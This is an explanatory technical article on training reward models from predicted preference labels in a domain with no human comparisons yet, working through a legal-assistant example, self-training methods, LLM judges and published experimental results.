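# Training a reward model on predicted preference labels in a domain that has no human feedback yet

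## Reward models, preference labels and a domain that has none

A reward model reads a prompt and a response and returns a score. Developers train it to give higher scores to responses that people prefer. Reward models are central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model to those comparisons. They then train the policy, the language model that writes the responses, to produce high-scoring ones.

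A new domain may have no human comparisons yet. Developers can instead have an existing model predict which response people would prefer, train a reward model on those predictions, and add human comparisons as they collect them. How well this works depends heavily on whether people in the new domain want the same things from an answer as the people whose choices trained the existing model.

According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers use comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for what people want from an answer, and telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. A trained reward model scores responses in place of people, and it can score many more than they could read. Outside training, developers also have the policy write N responses and use the reward model to pick the one to keep, which *RewardBench 2* (2025),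 a test suite for reward models, calls best-of-N sampling.

### From comparisons to scores

A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes the standard method, in which a language model writes both responses and a person picks one. The recorded choice is called a human label. The reward model is usually a language model with an extra output layer. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, this layer turns the model's internal state at the end of the text into a single number.

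People supply wins and losses, though, and the model supplies scores, so something has to connect the two. Nearly always it is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses, and σ, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If A scores 1.4 and B scores 0, the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4)), or about 0.80, so the reward model predicts that A would win about four comparisons in five.

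Training adjusts the model to make the choices people really made as probable as possible. For a pair in which a person preferred W to L, the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

loss = −log σ(r(W) − r(L))

In the earlier pair, A scores 1.4 and B scores 0. If the person picked A, the loss is −ln 0.802, about 0.22, and training widens the gap a little. If the person picked B, the loss is −ln 0.198, about 1.62, and training narrows the gap by about four times as much. Over many thousands of pairs, these adjustments produce scores that match most of the choices.

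The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to both does not change the predicted preference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, states the general result that shifting all the scores for a prompt by the same amount leaves every predicted preference unchanged. A score of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself. The book also notes that the comparisons do not fully determine rewards outside the data's coverage, and a new subject is outside that coverage almost by definition.

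The scores also reflect the preferences of the people who made the comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) stresses that the true reward is unobserved and that the model only approximates its raters' preferences. It also stresses that pooling many raters' choices produces a score that depends on which people the developers asked and how they combined the answers, rather than a neutral human preference.

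### Legal questions, and no lawyer yet

Suppose a company has trained a reward model on comparisons of general chat and now wants an assistant for legal questions, but no lawyer has yet compared two answers. General chat is the source domain, where human labels exist, and legal questions are the new domain, where the company needs the reward model but has no labels.

A tenant asks whether a landlord may keep the deposit. Response A says in five paragraphs that the landlord must pay it back. Response B says in three sentences that the answer depends on local law and the state of the flat, and that the tenant should check the lease for a deadline. The chat raters liked long, confident answers, so the reward model scores A at 1.4 and B at 0, which gives the earlier probability of 0.80 that A is preferred. When lawyers later compare such answers, they will prefer the short, qualified one.

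The chat raters' taste for length and confidence is realistic. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, and Lambert lists wordiness among the habits that pass from preference data into models. The figure of 0.80 may accurately estimate what chat raters would choose, but it is a bad estimate of what lawyers would choose, and the error is in the same direction on every pair that sets length and confidence against caution. This consistent departure from the lawyers' preferences is label bias. Random errors tend to cancel over many pairs, but label bias does not, so more predictions of the same sort would not help.

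Paying lawyers for preference labels first is the obvious remedy, but it takes money and time. Lambert describes a six-week contract with a data vendor that costs about $500,000, which he considers small. The vendor delivers weekly batches. The first weeks go to calibrating the instructions, and teams can expect to discard a larger share of the early batches for poor quality. They hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. Buyers must book labelers for mathematics or coding weeks ahead, and vendors tend to serve large or famous customers first. Labelers are even scarcer in specialist subjects. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (Kage, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2026) notes that in scientific fields, where only experts can annotate the data, the cost is often prohibitive.

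Many products collect free feedback by asking users to choose between two responses or click a thumb up or down, but a product has no users before its launch. Lawyers willing to label also need responses to compare. Lambert reports that preference data is most useful when it is on-policy, meaning that the responses came from the policy being trained or a closely related one. Comparisons of an early version's legal answers therefore lose some of their value as the policy changes. For these reasons, many new teams collect no human data and instead use AI feedback or a reward model trained by someone else.

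### Predicted labels, hard and soft

A predicted label is a model's estimate of the choice a person would have made, treated in training as if it were a human label. The older term, pseudo-label, is still common. The model that predicts the labels is called the teacher, and the reward model that trains on them is called the student. They can be different models, but *Self Training with Ensemble of Teacher Models* (2021) describes the usual case as self-training, in which one model labels examples and then learns from its own labels.

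A hard label records only which response won. Human labels are usually hard by the time they reach the reward model, even when the rater used a scale. Lambert gives the example of early RLHF work that let people mark eight levels of preference and then reduced each mark to a win or a loss. A soft label gives the probability that each response wins. For the tenant's question, the chat reward model, acting as teacher, could supply the hard label "A wins" or the soft label "A 0.80, B 0.20".

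The loss accommodates both. Write q for the probability that the label gives to A, and p for the probability that the student gives to A:

loss = −[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)]

With a hard label, q is 1 or 0 and the expression reduces to the earlier one. The loss keeps falling as the score gap grows, so a student that trains long enough on "A wins" can end up giving A a much higher probability than its teacher did. With q = 0.80, the loss is lowest when p is also 0.80, which happens at a score gap of ln 4, about 1.39. The soft label is useful because it preserves the teacher's uncertainty, but that uncertainty is about chat raters' preferences, and the label contains no more information about lawyers' preferences than a hard label does.

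### Three situations that look alike

Research on predicted labels covers several different problems under similar names, and a result from one can easily pass for evidence about another.

Often the unlabeled pairs come from a domain that already has human labels. For example, a developer may have human comparisons for some chat responses and train a teacher model on them to label many more. The prompts are of the same kind and the raters' tastes are the same, so the teacher's errors come mainly from having seen too few examples. The developer can also set aside some human labels to measure how often the teacher is right. One argument for predicted labels in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is that nobody can collect comparisons for every conceivable domain. But for two of the three models trained in the paper, the labeled and unlabeled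 pairs came from a single collection of comparisons.

By contrast, the legal assistant has no preference labels for its answers, so its teacher is trained on chat comparisons instead. The teacher's errors therefore include cases where lawyers would disagree with chat raters. The company can't measure those errors without legal labels, so the teacher could be accurate on held-out chat comparisons and still be inaccurate on legal answers.

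A developer can also use a general language model as a judge instead of training a preference model. The judge takes an instruction, perhaps with a few examples, and outputs which response is better. *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) fits this into the same framework by treating it as self-training with an empty set of labeled pairs. That set is empty because the developer doesn't train the judge on labeled pairs, whereas in the legal case the domain itself has no labels. The two conditions can occur together, as when a judge compares legal answers, or separately, as when it compares chat responses and many human labels exist to check it. Using a judge avoids the chat reward model's particular training data, but the judge may still favor long and confident answers, since the makers of general chat models commonly tune them on similar human preferences.

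### Where the method comes from

Training a machine on its own guesses is a much older idea than language models. Scudder (1965), in *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, studied a device that learns to detect a fixed but unknown pattern. When a teacher supplies the right answers, the device converges to the best possible detector. Scudder calculated that a device trained on its own output instead does not converge to the best detector, but performs almost as well in any practical case.

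Thirty years later, the idea worked in language processing. In *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* (1995), Yarowsky trained a program to distinguish the living sense of "plant" from the factory sense. Out of 7,538 occurrences, he tagged the 82 that appeared with the word "life" and the 106 that appeared with "manufacturing", leaving 7,350 untagged. A classifier trained on these 188 seeds then guessed the rest. The program added only the guesses above a chosen probability, called a confidence threshold, to the training set, then retrained and repeated the cycle until nothing changed. Accuracy in the paper's tests exceeded 96%. The method also used the fact that a word nearly always keeps one sense within a document, which let the program correct some of its wrong guesses. Preference pairs have no obvious counterpart to this regularity.

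Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, applied the technique to deep neural networks and gave the labels their name. On a standard set of handwritten digits with 600 labeled, adding predicted labels for the unlabeled ones cut the error rate from 8.57% to 5.03%. Lee started the weight of the predicted labels in the loss at zero and raised it slowly, because too much weight disturbed learning even on the digits with true labels.

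Early work with preferences used simulated robots, comparing short clips of movement and applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the sum of the rewards over each clip. In *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Wong and Lin (2020) collected an initial set of preferences between clips of walking and running robots, fitted a simple regression model to them, and used it to predict some of the later ones. This cut the human input by up to 30% without much loss in the robots' performance, although the "human" was a program that chose whichever clip had the higher true reward.

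Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, built the version closest to present practice. Their reward model learns from labeled pairs and, in the same step, from unlabeled pairs to which it has assigned hard labels itself:

loss = loss on labeled pairs + λ × loss on self-labeled pairs with confidence above τ

The weight λ was 1, and the threshold τ was 0.99 or 0.999 depending on the task. Lowering τ to 0.95 made results worse on a walking task. SURF suggests that a choice between two outcomes needs a higher threshold than the many-class image problems where 0.95 was customary. On a task where a robot arm opens a window, SURF needed 400 comparisons to match an agent trained directly on the true reward, while PEBBLE, the method it builds on, needed 2,500.

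Part of that saving came from a separate technique, cropping the clips to make extra training examples, but on the walking task the predicted labels brought a clear improvement by themselves. In tests with between 50 and 400 comparisons, the full method helped most at 50 and 100, where labels were scarcest. The test conditions were favorable. A script answered every comparison according to the true reward, so the labels were free of rater fatigue and disagreement, and the labeled and unlabeled clips showed the same robot attempting the same task under the same rule. In the legal example, Park and colleagues showed that a few hundred comparisons from lawyers might work as well as a few thousand, but they did not test whether comparisons from chat raters could replace those from lawyers.

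Starting in 2024, He and colleagues and Pace and colleagues applied the same methods to reward models for language. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) described a mixed system in which language models do much of the labeling and the developers add human labels in successive rounds to improve it.

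## Where the first predictions come from and how well they carry over

A company with no human comparisons of legal answers can get its first predicted labels from the chat reward model it already has, from a general language model asked to judge the answers, or from a new reward model trained on unrated legal text. Any of these can supply thousands of labels on the first day.

### A reward model from another domain

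A reward model from a source domain is the easiest teacher to set up because the company can apply it to legal answers unchanged, as in the tenant's example. However, its labels will be wrong wherever lawyers and chat raters disagree.

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, measured how much accuracy a teacher loses when moved to new data. They used three datasets about helpfulness (Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three about harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). The datasets in each group share a purpose but differ in most other ways. Prompts average 565 tokens (words or pieces of words) in HelpSteer3 and 162 in Anthropic Helpful, and preferred responses average 389 and 56. The labels used as correct answers also have different origins. Anthropic's record people's choices between two responses, HelpSteer3's combine graded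 preferences from several people, and UltraFeedback's are derived from ratings by GPT-4.

For each dataset, Le and colleagues split the training pairs in half. They trained a small teacher on the dataset's own labels for the first half, then used it to put soft labels on the second half. A larger student learned from those soft labels alone. One set of experiments used a Llama teacher with 1 billion parameters and a Llama student with 8 billion. The other used a Qwen teacher with 1.7 billion parameters and a Qwen student with 8 billion. Researchers call this arrangement weak-to-strong generalization and use it to study whether a model can learn from a supervisor less capable than itself.

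Le and colleagues then tested the teacher and student on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on the other two datasets in the group. The tests on those two datasets were zero-shot, meaning that they had used no pairs from them to train the teacher, predict the labels or train the student.

The table gives the Llama results for helpfulness. Each figure is the percentage of test pairs on which a model scored the preferred response higher, so guessing would give 50. The last column is for an 8-billion-parameter model that learned from the training dataset's own labels instead of predicted ones.

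| Test pairs | Training pairs | Teacher | Student | Same size as student, original labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | Anthropic Helpful | 69.5 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback | 62.1 | 62.7 | 64.7 |
| Anthropic Helpful | HelpSteer3 | 53.0 | 54.4 | 61.0 |
| HelpSteer3 | HelpSteer3 | 74.0 | 75.7 | 79.3 |
| HelpSteer3 | UltraFeedback | 64.5 | 70.3 | 71.3 |
| HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | 64.3 | 68.9 | 67.8 |
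| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 74.9 | 76.7 | 77.3 |
| UltraFeedback | Anthropic Helpful | 65.5 | 70.5 | 71.5 |
| UltraFeedback | HelpSteer3 | 63.9 | 68.7 | 73.5 |

The HelpSteer3 teacher was right on 74% of pairs from its own dataset but only 53% of pairs from Anthropic Helpful, which is barely better than guessing. On each test set, a teacher trained on another dataset scored 7 to 17 points lower than one trained on the same dataset as the test set. More training data did not make up for this. The Anthropic Helpful teacher was trained on 57,698 pairs, yet on HelpSteer3 it scored almost ten points lower than a teacher trained on 8,854 HelpSteer3 pairs.

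The harmlessness results are less consistent. On PKU-SafeRLHF's test pairs, the Llama teacher trained on that dataset scored 85.9%, while the one trained on only 3,931 pairs from RAIL scored 93.6%. But on Anthropic Harmless, the PKU-SafeRLHF teacher scored only 61.6%, compared with 70.0% for the teacher trained on Anthropic Harmless itself. A source domain can therefore work better than expected or much worse, and a developer needs some labels from the new domain to find out which.

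### Measuring what the student gains

Le and colleagues compare each student with its teacher in three ways. A(model, D) is a model's accuracy on dataset D, S is the source dataset, and T is another dataset in the same group.

Weak-to-strong raw gain = A(student, S) − A(teacher, S)

Absolute out-of-distribution gain = A(student, T) − A(teacher, T)

Net transfer score = absolute out-of-distribution gain − max(0, A(teacher, S) − A(student, S))

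The net transfer score subtracts any accuracy the student loses on the source dataset from its gain on the new one. In a method called SEAM, the larger model writes out reasons for each choice and the small teacher picks the final label. The Llama student trained with SEAM scored 9.95 points above its teacher on Anthropic Helpful but 15.67 points below it on HelpSteer3, the source dataset, so its net transfer score on Anthropic Helpful is −5.72.

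All three measures are relative to the teacher, so they can be positive even when both models are poor. The plainly trained HelpSteer3 student in the table has a raw gain of 1.71 and a gain of 1.46 on Anthropic Helpful, but it still gets almost half the pairs there wrong.

In 24 tests on another dataset, across both model families and both groups of datasets, the student trained plainly on predicted labels beat its teacher 22 times and tied once. In the remaining test, the Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 59.39% on Anthropic Helpful against its teacher's 59.43%, which is no real difference.

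The clear drops in accuracy on other datasets came from more elaborate training methods. One method adds a term to the loss that rewards confident predictions. With it, the Llama student trained on Anthropic Harmless gained 3.26 points on that dataset but ended 0.31 points below its teacher on RAIL. With SEAM, another of these methods, the Qwen student trained on PKU-SafeRLHF reached 91.3% on that dataset, 3.4 points above its teacher. This was the best result of the four methods tested, so a developer choosing by accuracy in the source domain would have picked SEAM. On Anthropic Harmless, however, the same student scored 55.1%, 8.5 points below its teacher.

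Le and colleagues also asked how much of the shortfall comes from using predicted labels. On average, the plain student scored 6.37 points lower on another dataset than a model of the same size trained on that dataset's own labels. A model trained on the source dataset's original labels scored 5.22 points lower. Predicted labels account for the remaining 1.15 points, so even a perfect teacher for the source domain would close less than a fifth of the gap. These averages include the harmlessness cases where an outside model did better than the local one. Moving from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful, the shortfall was 18.2 points with predicted labels and 11.7 with original labels.

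The legal company would more naturally have its teacher label legal pairs, but every predicted label in the study is for a pair from the source dataset. This is as if the company had its teacher label more chat responses and then used the student on legal answers. The study does indicate how good labels in a new domain might be, since a teacher's accuracy on another dataset is also the accuracy of the hard labels it would predict there. But it doesn't show what a student would learn from those labels, because Le and colleagues measured how well a teacher and its student carry over to a new domain and did not test adapting them to it.

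### Keeping the student close to its starting point

Le and colleagues suspect that part of the loss happens inside the student. A pretrained language model already has internal features that help to judge many kinds of answers, and training on one preference dataset may bend them toward features that work only there. Their remedy, representation anchoring, keeps a frozen copy of the student as it was before this training. Both copies process the same responses, and the loss includes a penalty for the distance between their internal states:

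loss = loss on predicted labels + λ × distance from the frozen copy

The distance is the squared difference between the two copies' states, averaged over the tokens of each response and added up for the two responses in the pair. In the main version, Le and colleagues measure it at the last layer, just before the score. They set λ to 0.0001. Training takes about 14% longer than usual, and they discard the frozen copy afterwards.

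For the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3, anchoring raised accuracy on Anthropic Helpful from 54.4% to 61.2%, about what the same model achieved with HelpSteer3's original labels. Over the whole study, anchoring cut the part of the shortfall due to predicted labels from 1.15 points to 0.23. It also raised the HelpSteer3 student's success rate at picking the best of four UltraFeedback responses from 45.2% to 48.9%.

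Anchoring does not always help. The anchored student beat the plain one in nine of the 12 helpfulness tests on another dataset. The Llama student trained on Anthropic Helpful dropped from 68.9% to 66.3% on HelpSteer3. The Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 fell to 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful, 2.6 points below its teacher, and neither a stronger penalty nor anchoring the middle layers fixed this. The larger Qwen model scored only 58.4% on Anthropic Helpful even when trained on HelpSteer3's original labels, so the mismatch between the two datasets is more likely the cause than the predicted labels.

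It is also unclear why anchoring works when it does. Le and colleagues got their best results with the smallest of the three λ values they tried, so a weaker penalty might do better still. Penalizing changes to the model's weights, instead of its internal states, gave a larger gain over the teacher on UltraFeedback (9.0 points against 7.9) but a smaller one on Anthropic Helpful (4.2 against 8.2). Le and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets differ in prompts, responses and raters at once, so they cannot show that drift in the internal states causes the losses. For the legal assistant, anchoring might preserve what the pretrained model has learned about law, but the labels would still reflect chat raters' preference for confident answers.

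### A general language model as judge

A judge works from a written instruction and can rate each response separately instead of choosing between two. When its labels replace human labels in training a policy, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

*Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report for a family of open language models, describes a large-scale example. A judge with 235 billion parameters rated each response separately on four aspects, and for each aspect it could produce only a digit from 1 to 5. The developers took the average of the five digits, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. For example, if the judge gives probability 0.1 to a 3, 0.6 to a 4 and 0.3 to a 5, the rating is 0.3 + 2.4 + 1.5 = 4.2. This separates responses that would otherwise tie. The final score is the mean of the four ratings, and the developers scored more than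 6.2 million responses this way.

The four aspects measured nearly the same thing, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.92. Adding an aspect to the rubric may therefore not be enough to handle a new domain. A legal company could add one called "appropriate caution" and still get scores close to the judge's general opinion of the answer.

Labels from a judge are cheap. *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates that having one judge label ten public preference datasets, about 850,000 pairs in total, would cost about $1,980 at the prices for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The human labeling contract that Lambert describes cost about $500,000. *Codifying the Judge* (2026) replaces the judge with 80 short programs, so the developer pays once to create them and nothing more for each additional pair. In the experiment, the programs relabeled 20,000 pairs, which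 were then used to train a small reward model.

Fan and colleagues list several weaknesses of judges documented in earlier research: judges favor a response because of its position, change their verdicts when the wording of the instruction changes, and have stylistic biases. They can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. Position bias is the easiest to deal with. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of judging websites built to a user's request, runs every comparison in both orders and averages the two accuracies. But swapping the order only helps with errors that depend on it. The tenant's five-paragraph answer is the longer one in either position, so a judge that favors length will choose it both times.

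One advantage of a judge over a finished reward model is that the developer can tell it what to look for. *JudgeProfile* (2026) argues that a judge's skill at perceiving qualities in a response doesn't determine whose standards it should apply, and that developers should specify which qualities come first and how to trade them off. The legal company could instruct its judge to prefer an answer that names the conditions it depends on over one that sounds certain. But the company would have to know what lawyers want before any lawyer has compared two answers. It could learn some of this from professional rules and from talking to a few lawyers, though probably not how much brevity a lawyer would give up for one more caveat.

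Another option, once a few example comparisons exist, is to add them to the instruction. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) proved in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that in a much simplified transformer, even unlimited examples are not always enough to recover a new person's preferences exactly. That limit may not apply to a full language model, and examples could still improve a judge without making it exact.

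### Reward models from text that nobody rated

Legal text is plentiful even where comparisons of legal responses are scarce. Fan and colleagues tested whether unrated text can train a reward model, using web pages about mathematics. They cut the text into chunks of 1,536 tokens, using the first 512 tokens of each chunk as the prompt and the remaining 1,024 as the response. In a batch of 32 chunks, each prompt's true continuation counts as preferred over the 31 continuations from other chunks, so one batch yields 32 × 31 = 992 preference pairs.

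The reward model then trains on these pairs with the usual Bradley-Terry loss and a small penalty on the square of each score. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences between scores, and with such noisy labels, training without the penalty can inflate the scores until a few responses get extreme ones. The penalty's effect was clearest in best-of-N sampling on grade-school mathematics problems, where accuracy rose with N and then leveled off. Without the penalty, accuracy peaked at a small N and eventually fell below that of picking a response at random.

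Training on 11 million tokens improved a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's score on RewardBench 2 by up to 7.7 points over the same model with an untrained scoring layer. The gains were up to 16.1 points on mathematics, 5.4 on safety and 7.4 on the remaining categories. These figures are the best results at any point during training, and the starting score was low. The finished model scored 36.2, while an instruction-tuned Qwen model with 7 billion parameters reached 57.0 with the same method.

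According to Fan and colleagues, matching openings to continuations teaches a model about preferences because the wrong continuations are nearly right. Many chunks in a batch come from the same web page, so they share a topic, vocabulary and style, and the model has to work out which text follows from the opening. When they cut the text only at the ends of sentences, which left fewer neighboring chunks in each batch, the gain on RewardBench 2 shrank from 7.7 points to 0.8. Whether a response follows from its prompt matters in every domain, which may be why training on mathematics also raised the safety scores.

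Nothing in the procedure is specific to mathematics, so a company could run it on court decisions or published legal advice. But Fan and colleagues tested it only on mathematical text, and they acknowledge that the tight logical structure of such text may make the method work somewhat better there. In the tenant's case, both answers follow from the question, so training on continuations would favor the qualified one only to the extent that the legal writing in the collection is careful.

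Training a policy on these rewards gave a more modest result than one would expect from the benchmark. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy rose from 26.8% to 42.0% on a set of competition mathematics problems. Fan and colleagues repeated the run with a reward model whose scoring layer had never been trained, and the policy still reached 39.9%. So only 2.1 of the 15.2 points gained depended on what the reward model had learned from the web pages. One of the two comparison reward models, trained on curated preference pairs, brought the same policy to 43.9%.

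The method looks more useful as preparation for real labels. Fan and colleagues trained versions of the 3-billion-parameter model on a mixture of curated preference datasets. On RewardBench 2, the plain pretrained version gained 6.5 points and the version first trained on web pages gained 10.4. However, an instruction-tuned version gained 13.1 from the same data, and most developers already have an instruction-tuned model.

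Text from public forums already carries some information about human preferences. *WorldPM* (2025) trained preference models on data from StackExchange, Reddit and Quora, and found that further training on human preference datasets worked better when it started from these models, especially when the datasets were small. But results on subjective evaluations showed no trend as scale increased. This is discouraging for the legal assistant, because how much confidence and detail an answer should have is partly a matter of taste.

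A still simpler approach is to label responses by which model wrote them. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes an existing method that takes one response from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters and one from a 32-billion-parameter model in the same family, then labels the larger model's response as preferred, without a judge or rater. Melikidze and colleagues point out that the method only suits domains covered by that family's training data, and in their experiments it performed well with just one of the training algorithms they tried.

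### Judge or reward model as the labeler

A developer with both a judge and a reward model must decide which one labels the pairs. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) is an early account of that decision. More than 98% of the data used to align the model was synthetic. For the first rounds of preference data, NVIDIA had a judge compare each pair in both orders and kept the pair only if the verdicts agreed. For later rounds, it used its own reward model, trained on 10,000 examples that people had rated.

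NVIDIA switched to the reward model because it was more accurate than the judge on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. The difference was largest in the Chat-Hard category, where the two responses are difficult to tell apart. The reward model got 87% of those pairs right and the judge got 54%. NVIDIA considered this category especially important for labeling synthetic data.

That was a good reason for a general chat model in 2024, but it doesn't transfer easily to the legal company. The same report gives Chat-Hard scores of about 75% for one version of GPT-4 and 81% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the choice of judge accounted for much of the gap. On a group of older preference datasets in the report, the reward model scored 67.4%, below all three GPT-4 models in the comparison, which scored between 70.9% and 73.6%. NVIDIA attributes this to its reward model not having trained on data from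 those datasets, and the legal company's chat reward model would likewise not have trained on legal answers. According to *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, a reward model can be more accurate than an off-the-shelf judge, and cheaper to run, if it has enough training data from the domain.

The choice of labeler varies across later technical reports. *Apertus* (2025) chose it by type of prompt. Another language model sorted the prompts into 380,537 ordinary ones and 72,698 controversial ones, on which people's answers depend on their ideology. An existing reward model scored the responses to the ordinary prompts, and a judge assessed how well each response to the controversial ones followed a written set of values. A year later, the preference data for *Apertus 1.5* came from the judge with four aspects. Melikidze and colleagues also label their pairs with a large language model, mainly so that others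 can repeat their experiments at scale, and say they do not aim to replace human preferences entirely.

The division in *Apertus* is a sensible starting point for the legal company. A chat reward model may be adequate for deciding whether an answer is readable and addresses the question, because lawyers and chat raters probably agree on those points. For caution and legal accuracy, a judge with written instructions is the better first choice. The company can correct the instructions as soon as a lawyer objects to them, but it would need new comparisons to correct the reward model.

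## How a reward model is trained on its own predicted labels

Whichever teacher the legal company picks, it can train a student on the teacher's labels and then use that student as the next teacher. For a reward model, the usual loop has five steps:

1. Take a reward model from another domain, or train one on whatever human labels exist.
2. Use it to predict the winner of every unlabeled pair, and record the probability it gives to that winner.
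3. Drop every pair whose probability falls below the confidence threshold τ.
4. Train a student on the predicted labels that remain, plus any human labels.
5. Make the student the new teacher and go back to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds or until accuracy on held-out human labels stops rising.

The company has no held-out legal labels, so it would have to fix the number of rounds in advance. Each round repeats step 2 on all the unlabeled pairs, so a pair that fails the threshold in one round can pass it in the next, and its label can change. With τ at 0.8, the tenant's pair passes the threshold in the first round, at 0.802, so the wrong label "A wins" enters the training set.

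### When self-training changes nothing

It is not obvious how a model can improve by training on its own predictions. Write m for the score difference r(A) − r(B), so that the student gives A the probability σ(m). With q again the label's probability for A, the earlier loss becomes

loss = −[q log σ(m) + (1 − q) log(1 − σ(m))]

The derivative of log σ(m) is 1 − σ(m), and the derivative of log(1 − σ(m)) is −σ(m). The gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as m changes, is therefore

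d loss / dm = −q(1 − σ(m)) + (1 − q)σ(m) = σ(m) − q

Training moves m against this gradient, and moves it further when the gradient is larger. If the labels are soft and the student starts as an exact copy of the teacher, q equals σ(m) on every pair, so the gradient is zero and the student's weights don't change. A chat reward model trained this way on legal pairs would stay the same no matter how many pairs were used. Dropping the uncertain pairs makes no difference, because the gradient is also zero on the pairs that remain.

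Hard labels do produce a gradient, and it widens the score difference that each label came from. If m is positive, the label is "A wins", so q is 1, the gradient σ(m) − 1 is negative, and training raises m. If m is negative, q is 0, the gradient σ(m) is positive, and training lowers m. On the tenant's pair, the gradient is 0.802 − 1 = −0.198, so training moves the two scores further apart in the wrong direction.

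Widening the gap between scores doesn't by itself improve accuracy. If training doubled every score, the gap on the tenant's pair would go from 1.4 to 2.8 and the probability from 0.80 to 0.94, but every comparison would have the same winner as before. The model would only look more confident, and more of its labels would pass the threshold in the next round.

The size of the gradient also partly explains the effect of a confidence threshold. With a hard label, the size is one minus the model's confidence, so it is 0.45 for a prediction at 55%, 0.20 at 80% and 0.01 at 99%. Without a threshold, the least confident predictions therefore have the largest effect on training. A very high threshold probably makes the labels more accurate, but each one then changes the model very little.

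### Where an improvement can come from

Selecting only the confident labels may be one source of the improvement. Suppose a model labels 1,000 pairs and gets 700 right. It is right on 90% of the 400 pairs above the confidence threshold and on about 57% of the other 600. If a student trains on only those 400, 10% of its training labels are wrong, compared with 30% if it trains on all 1,000. He et al. consider this step essential and warn that training on every predicted label gives a final model that performs the same as the first. But selection works only if more confident labels are also more accurate in the new domain. On legal pairs, some of the chat reward model's most confident labels may be for the longest answers.

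Another source is generalization from confident cases to uncertain ones. All pairs share the same weights, so a small training step on pair 1 also changes the score difference on pair 2:

change in m₂ ≈ −η (σ(m₁) − q₁) (∇m₁ · ∇m₂)

Here η is the learning rate, and ∇m lists how much a pair's score difference responds to each weight. The dot product is large when the two pairs depend on the same weights in the same way. Through this term, a confident pair can reverse the label of an uncertain one. Suppose the chat model gives a confident label favoring an answer about the tenant's deposit over one about mortgage rates. Training on that pair strengthens the weights that detect relevance, which may determine the label of a closer pair in which one answer drifts off topic. If a confident label is based on length, training spreads the preference for length in the same way, and such errors can grow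 over several rounds.

A student that does not start as a copy of its teacher can learn even from soft labels, because its σ(m) initially differs from q. It must fit the labels with its own features, and it may learn the teacher's consistent judgments more easily than the teacher's isolated mistakes. The method of He and colleagues restarts every round from the original language model, mainly because a second pass over preference data tends to cause overfitting. *PerSPL* (2026) resets the reward model to random values before each round. The student can also be larger than its teacher, as in Le and colleagues' experiments.

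Developers can also add noise by altering a pair after the teacher has labeled it. The student's m then comes from the altered pair and q from the original, so the gradient is usually not zero even when the student is a copy of the teacher. This trains the student to make the same prediction despite the alteration. SURF did this by cropping the robot clips. He et al. shuffle the order of the two responses, because their models read both at once and can favor one position.

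### What the loop gained with few labels, and with none

He et al. (2024) ran the loop on models that are small and old by now. Two of them, Gemma-2B and Llama3-8B, were general language models trained to read a prompt with two responses and output the letter of the better one. The letter's probability was used as the confidence. The data was a mixture of eight public preference datasets with about 700,000 pairs. Gemma-2B received a quarter of the human or AI labels that came with the data, Llama3-8B received a sixteenth, and the remaining pairs were used without their labels.

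The third model, PairRM, has 0.4 billion parameters and was already trained as a reward model. It received 990,000 unlabeled pairs from a separate collection and no new labels. The threshold was 0.8 throughout. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, averaged over its four categories.

| Model | Labels supplied | Before the loop | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Trained on all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
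| Gemma-2B | 175,000 | 52.4 | 55.3 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 65.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 43,750 | 68.8 | 79.0 | 82.8 | 84.2 | 86.2 |
| PairRM | none | 58.0 | 68.7 | 69.0 | 70.1 | – |

With self-training, Llama3-8B closed 88% of the gap to the model trained on all the labels, and Gemma-2B closed 76%. The 88% figure makes the method look slightly better than it is. Llama3-8B scored 83.7 with a quarter of the labels and no self-training, so most of the dataset's labels added little. He and colleagues therefore gave the model only a sixteenth of the labels, to leave room for improvement. It is fairer to say that self-training helped about as much as another 131,000 labels, which is still a large saving in labels.

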